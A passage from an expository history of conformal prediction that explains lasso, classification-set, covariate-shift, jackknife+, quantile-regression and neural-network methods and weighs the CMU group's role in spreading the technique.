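The last row is weak evidence that splitting barely lengthens the intervals. The reported test error, the average squared error on new cases, is 1.009 for both methods, barely above the noise variance of 1. According to the description, ten features had coefficients of ±1. If those features had a variance of 1, standard large-sample formulas would give even the best-tuned ridge regression a test error of about 3.6 from 500 cases and 6.7 from 250. The simulated features therefore seem to have carried almost no signal, so halving the data could do little harm. With features of variance 1, split intervals would be roughly a third longer than full ones. In Setting C, where the model had only 50 cases to learn from after the split, they were 21% longer. Splitting cannot be used this way with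 ordinary least squares on 490 features, because 250 cases are too few to determine the coefficients.

Simulations of this kind cannot show that the method works on real data. The computer draws every case independently from one distribution, so the theorem already guarantees the coverage, and the experiment mainly checks the code. It does not test whether next year's house sales are exchangeable with last year's. The averages in the table also do not show how coverage varies between kinds of cases. The lengths depend on the simulation settings, two of which were chosen to violate the competing method's assumptions.

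### An exact shortcut for the lasso

Lei (2017) found another way to save time besides splitting the sample. *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy* shows how to run full conformal prediction for the lasso without a grid of candidates. The journal version appeared in 2019.

Lei's method begins with the lasso fit to the n past cases. If the candidate outcome equals the model's own prediction, adding it to the data changes nothing, so this fit is already the right one for that candidate. As the candidate moves away by an amount t, the coefficients move in straight lines,

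β̂(t) = β̂(tₖ) + η(t − tₖ),

until some coefficient reaches zero or leaves it. At that point, tₖ₊₁, the direction η changes, and a formula gives the new one. The residuals therefore also follow straight lines between these points, and simple algebra finds where the candidate's residual becomes too large. The prediction set is a union of intervals, usually just one, with exact end points. The derivation assumes that coefficients enter or leave one at a time, and the calculation starts again for each new case.

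The derivation also shows that full conformal intervals are shortest at an intermediate penalty. A weak penalty gives small residuals, but the fit can then shift toward the candidate, making it look less unusual than it is. Strengthening the penalty makes the fit more stable but less accurate.

### Prediction sets for labels

In classification, the size of a prediction set is the number of labels in it. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016, published in a journal in 2019), Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman asked which method gives the fewest labels on average for a given marginal coverage. If the true probability p(y|x) of each label is known, the best method is to keep every label whose probability is at least a threshold t, which is the same for all cases. They note that Vovk and co-authors proved an equivalent result for conformal prediction in 2016.

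Suppose a third of all animal photographs are sharp, a third are blurred and a third are dark, with the following probabilities. At a 90% target, the threshold is 0.35.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | Prediction set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | cat | 95% |
| Blurred | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | cat, dog | 95% |
| Dark | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | cat, dog | 80% |

Adding a label to the sets for one kind of photograph always raises the average size by a third of a label, and it raises coverage in proportion to the label's probability. Taking the entries in descending order therefore reaches the 90% target with the fewest labels. The first five entries, 0.95, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, add up to 2.70, which gives a coverage of 2.70/3, or 90%, and an average set size of 5/3, or about 1.67 labels. Replacing any of them with an entry left out would lower coverage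 without reducing the average size. The general proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests that rests on the same trade-off.

The sets with the smallest average size cover only 80% of the dark photographs. Reaching at least 90% for each kind of photograph would require giving the dark ones all three labels, which would raise the average to 2. Coverage can also be low for rare labels. If 95% of cases belong to one class, a method that always outputs that class has 95% coverage but misses every case in the other classes. Sadinle and colleagues therefore also derived a version with a separate threshold for each class, which guarantees coverage for each.

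In practice the method estimates the probabilities by fitting a classifier to half of the data. It then records the estimated probability of the true label for each of the m cases in the other half. The threshold is the ⌊(m + 1)α⌋th smallest of these probabilities, so with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target it is the 10th smallest. Coverage holds however bad the estimates are, but the sets are the smallest possible only if the estimates are right.

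The optimal rule can also output an empty set. Suppose 95% of the photographs were sharp. Labelling only the sharp ones "cat" would give coverage of 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%. The threshold would rise to 0.95, and every blurred or dark photograph would get no label. An empty set is always wrong, but it can alert the user to an ambiguous case or to one that fits none of the classes. In an earlier paper on two classes, Lei had ruled out empty sets by assigning one class to all such cases, which hid the ambiguity.

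Sadinle and colleagues offered two remedies, which don't reduce coverage because they only add labels. The first fills each empty set with the most probable label. This adds little to the average size, but in the example it gives the dark photograph the single label "cat", which has a probability of only 0.45. The second lowers the threshold until no set is empty. With K labels, a threshold of 1/K is always low enough, because the largest of K probabilities cannot be smaller than that. It may be lower than necessary. In the example 0.45 would be enough, and 1/3 also adds "dog" to the sets for the blurred and dark photographs. With 1,000 labels, a threshold of 0.001 could produce very long lists. For such problems they suggested giving each class its own threshold and lowering the thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the class that adds the fewest labels on average. In a simulation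 with three classes and 95% coverage for each, this removed all the empty sets and left an average of 1.028 labels per set.

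## How the work reached machine learning

The CMU group published most of these papers in statistics journals, and the work reached machine learning largely through other people. The main one was Ryan Tibshirani, who co-wrote the 2018 regression paper and belonged to both the statistics and machine learning departments at CMU. By 2019 he was writing about conformal prediction with Aaditya Ramdas, a colleague in the statistics department, and the statisticians Rina Barber of the University of Chicago and Emmanuel Candès of Stanford. The four wrote the paper on the limits of conditional coverage and two others that extended the method.

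### Three extensions from 2019

A model calibrated on sales of mostly small houses may later price mostly large ones, which breaks exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where the mix of features changes but the relation between features and outcome does not. The method weights each calibration score by w(x), the density of its features among the new cases divided by their density among the old ones. If w is twice as high for large houses as for small ones, each large house in the calibration set counts twice as much as each small one in setting the cutoff. With the correct w, coverage is again at least 1 − α.

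They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, resampling the test cases to create a shift with a known w. At a 90% target, ordinary split intervals covered 90.2% of the original test cases but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%. In practice, the user has to estimate w from the features of new cases. Unequal weights also make the cutoff less stable. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of calibration cases at (Σw)²/Σw², so 100 cases, half with weight 1 and half with weight 9, are equivalent to about 61 equally weighted cases.

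In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) wanted to avoid setting aside half of the data for calibration. The older jackknife, which the 2018 paper had also analyzed, omits each past case in turn, fits the model to the rest and records the residual of the omitted case. It then uses these residuals to set a margin around the full model's prediction. This can fail badly if the fit is unstable, and Barber and colleagues constructed examples in which the interval never contains the outcome. The jackknife+ instead takes each partial model's prediction for the new case, then subtracts and adds the residual of the case that model omitted to get a lower and an upper end. With 100 past cases and a 90% target, the interval runs from the 10th smallest lower end to the 91st smallest upper end.

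The jackknife+ guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% in this example. The factor of two comes from a counting argument that compares every pair among the n + 1 cases. The model is fitted without either case, and the one with the larger residual wins. The interval can miss only if the new case wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its comparisons. If s cases win that many, each of them loses to at most α(n + 1) − 1 of the others. Each of the s(s − 1)/2 pairs among them has a loser, so s is less than 2α(n + 1). By exchangeability, the new case is one of them with probability at most 2α.

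Barber and colleagues proved that no better general guarantee is possible for the jackknife+, but its coverage is usually close to the target. In a simulation of least squares with 100 cases and 100 features, the jackknife covered about half of the new outcomes and the jackknife+ about 90%. On real data with 200 training cases, split conformal intervals were sometimes much wider than jackknife+ intervals. The jackknife+ is closely related to cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk introduced in 2012. For a version that requires fewer model fits, Barber and colleagues adapted one of their two coverage bounds from work by Vovk and his co-authors.

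The third extension came from Stanford. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) set out to fix the nearly constant width of conformal intervals, which the 2018 paper had pointed out. They fit one model to the 5th percentile of the outcome and another to the 95th. On the calibration set, they measure how far each outcome lies outside this range, counting the distance as negative if the outcome lies inside. They then move both ends of the range outward by the usual quantile of these distances. If the models give $250,000 to $310,000 for a house and the quantile is $8,000, the interval becomes $242,000 to $318,000. A negative quantile would shorten the interval.

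In a simulation whose noise varied with the features, the Stanford method's intervals had an average length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for the basic split method and 2.86 for the version with scaled residuals. All three methods covered between 91% and 92%. The Stanford method also gave shorter intervals across eleven standard data sets. Kivaranovic and colleagues combined conformal prediction with quantile regression that year too. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the Stanford method typically gave tighter intervals than theirs, though Candès had helped develop the Stanford method.

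### A recipe for neural networks

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates, both at Berkeley, posted their tutorial in July 2021. The journal version, *Conformal Prediction*, followed in March 2023. They put the fast split method first and left full conformal prediction to a late chapter. They also supplied a few lines of Python for each procedure, with notebooks that run it on real data. Their opening example takes a trained image classifier as it is and adds a calibration step:

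1. Set aside labelled images that the network did not see in training.
2. For each image, compute one minus the probability that the network gives to the true label.
3. Find the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of these n scores and call it q.
4. For a new image, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the position is ⌈900.9⌉ = 901. If the 901st smallest score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. It can contain at most six labels, because seven such probabilities would add up to more than 1. Coverage averages 901/1,001, or just over 90%. For a particular calibration set, it usually lies between 88% and 92%.

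This is Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman's rule, restated in terms of one minus the probability. Angelopoulos and Bates cite the Sadinle paper's result on list length. The first guarantee in the tutorial includes an upper bound on coverage, which Tibshirani and colleagues trace to the 2018 paper. So machine-learning readers saw two of the CMU group's results on the first page of the exposition, along with a splitting method from Royal Holloway.

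This rule tends to cover hard images too rarely, so in 2020 Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed instead adding labels in descending order of probability until their total probability reaches a cutoff. If sets holding 93% of the estimated probability contain the true label for 90% of the calibration images, the cutoff is 93%.

In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) tried this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and got very long lists. A network's probabilities for hundreds of unlikely labels are mostly noise, so their order is close to random. When the true label is among them, the cutoff has to be very high to include it. To shorten the lists, they added a penalty to the running total for each label ranked below a chosen position.

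Suppose three labels have a total probability of 0.90 and the other 997 share the rest equally. At a cutoff of 0.95, the original method lists about 500 labels. With a penalty of 0.01 for each place after the fifth, it lists nine. The calibration step sets the cutoff after adding the penalty, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

The experiments used networks that others had trained, and many random splits of ImageNet's validation images. For one network, at a 90% target, the penalty cut the average list from 19 labels to 2, and coverage was almost exactly 90% with or without it. Adding labels until the network's own probabilities summed to 90%, without calibration, gave coverage below the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues knew of only four earlier works with conformal results on ImageNet. They credited the split method to the 2002 Royal Holloway paper and the 2018 CMU paper.

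### Drifting data, other losses and language models

Later extensions moved further from the CMU papers. Candès (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in 2022*, describes a method that he developed with Isaac Gibbs for data that change over time. It adjusts the working error rate after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a working rate of 0.100 to 0.091, which widens the next set, and a success raises it to 0.101. Whatever the data do, after T predictions the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ). Starting from α₁ = 0.1, that is 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 predictions. This is a guarantee about the long run, like the one the inventors had prized in their on-line setting, and says nothing about any single prediction.

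Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors introduced in 2022, limits the average size of an error instead of the probability of a miss. If a model marks the pixels of a scan that show a tumor, for example, the user can keep the average share of missed tumor pixels below 10%. One of the co-authors, Lihua Lei (not to be confused with Jing Lei), has also worked with Candès on the effects of treatments.

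Researchers have since applied conformal prediction to language models. The method used for image labels also works for multiple-choice questions, but free text has no short list of possible answers. In a 2026 theme issue of a Royal Society journal, Ashby and colleagues review 106 papers on the subject and sort them into six categories, according to *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’* by the issue's editors, Nguyen, Barber and colleagues.

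### Testimony

The strongest claim for the CMU group's influence is in the tutorial's historical notes. Angelopoulos and Bates write that Lei, Wasserman and colleagues popularized conformal prediction in the United States and introduced it to "thousands of researchers", including themselves, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani. They add that Vovk remembers Wasserman's involvement as a landmark in the field's history. They know first-hand only how they themselves learned of the method, and they give no basis for "thousands".

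Three of the other four have presented this history in lectures. Candès (2020), in *Conformal Prediction in 2020*, called Vovk, Lei and Wasserman "pioneers" on one slide. Two years later he reserved that word for Vovk and Shafer and called Lei and Wasserman "evangelists". In both talks he credited the split method to the 2002 paper. Barber, in *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, showed the 1998 Royal Holloway paper, the 2005 book and the 2018 CMU paper side by side as background. Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, wrote that Lei and Wasserman "sparked interest in statistics". He is their co-author, so he is not neutral, but his claim is narrower than the tutorial's. He lists the "explosion of interest" in machine learning separately, starting in 2020.

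The inventors have also given credit in print. Vovk and Gammerman co-wrote the 2026 preface by Nguyen and colleagues, which calls Lei and Wasserman's work on regression "pioneering" and cites both the 2014 and the 2018 papers. It praises their results on efficiency in large samples, which is more specific than crediting them with reviving the field. Its references also show who did the later work. They include nine papers co-written by Candès and three by Jing Lei, whose latest paper cited there is the 2019 one on the lasso.

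A CMU statistician's reading list, also titled *Conformal Prediction*, suggests one reason the CMU papers found readers. The statistician calls the 2005 book "brilliant and important, but badly-written" and strongly recommends the regression paper, while noting that friends and colleagues wrote it.

### The case that it would have happened anyway

The inventors kept working on the method. In 2012, when Lei and Wasserman had just posted their first preprints, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues hosted the first Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction and its Applications (COPA) in Greece. The symposium has been held every year since, and the 15th is scheduled for Gothenburg in September 2026. Tibshirani counted 36 papers on the subject by Vovk and his collaborators between 2009 and 2022. Besides cross-conformal prediction, they developed a version that outputs a probability distribution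 instead of a set.

Their line of work also had industrial users. Nguyen and colleagues report that the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca used conformal prediction and a related technique to reduce the number of compounds it had to test in the laboratory. They cite a 2017 paper co-written by Gammerman, so this is the inventors' own account. That paper came out before the CMU group's regression paper appeared in a journal. The *Washington Post*'s 2020 election-night forecasts belong to the other branch. Candès describes the method as a variation on conformalized quantile regression with weights.

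Deep learning also created a demand that had not existed in 2011. Angelopoulos and Bates attribute the field's growth to the spread of machine learning, which they say made people notice that a bare prediction is not enough. The timing fits this explanation, since the surge came about nine years after the first CMU preprint. By 2022 Candès put the output at "thousands of papers/year", while Tibshirani wrote of thousands since 2020. Neither gave a source, and a count of papers would not separate the effect of demand from the CMU group's influence. Two teams combined conformal prediction with quantile regression in the same year, which also suggests that the next steps did not depend on any one group.

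More than demand led Berkeley and Stanford researchers to choose this method over others. Angelopoulos and colleagues rejected Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of networks, both established ways to measure uncertainty, because these methods required changing the network or training many copies of it. Split conformal prediction required neither. It had been available since 2002, but the Berkeley authors say they learned of conformal prediction from the CMU group.
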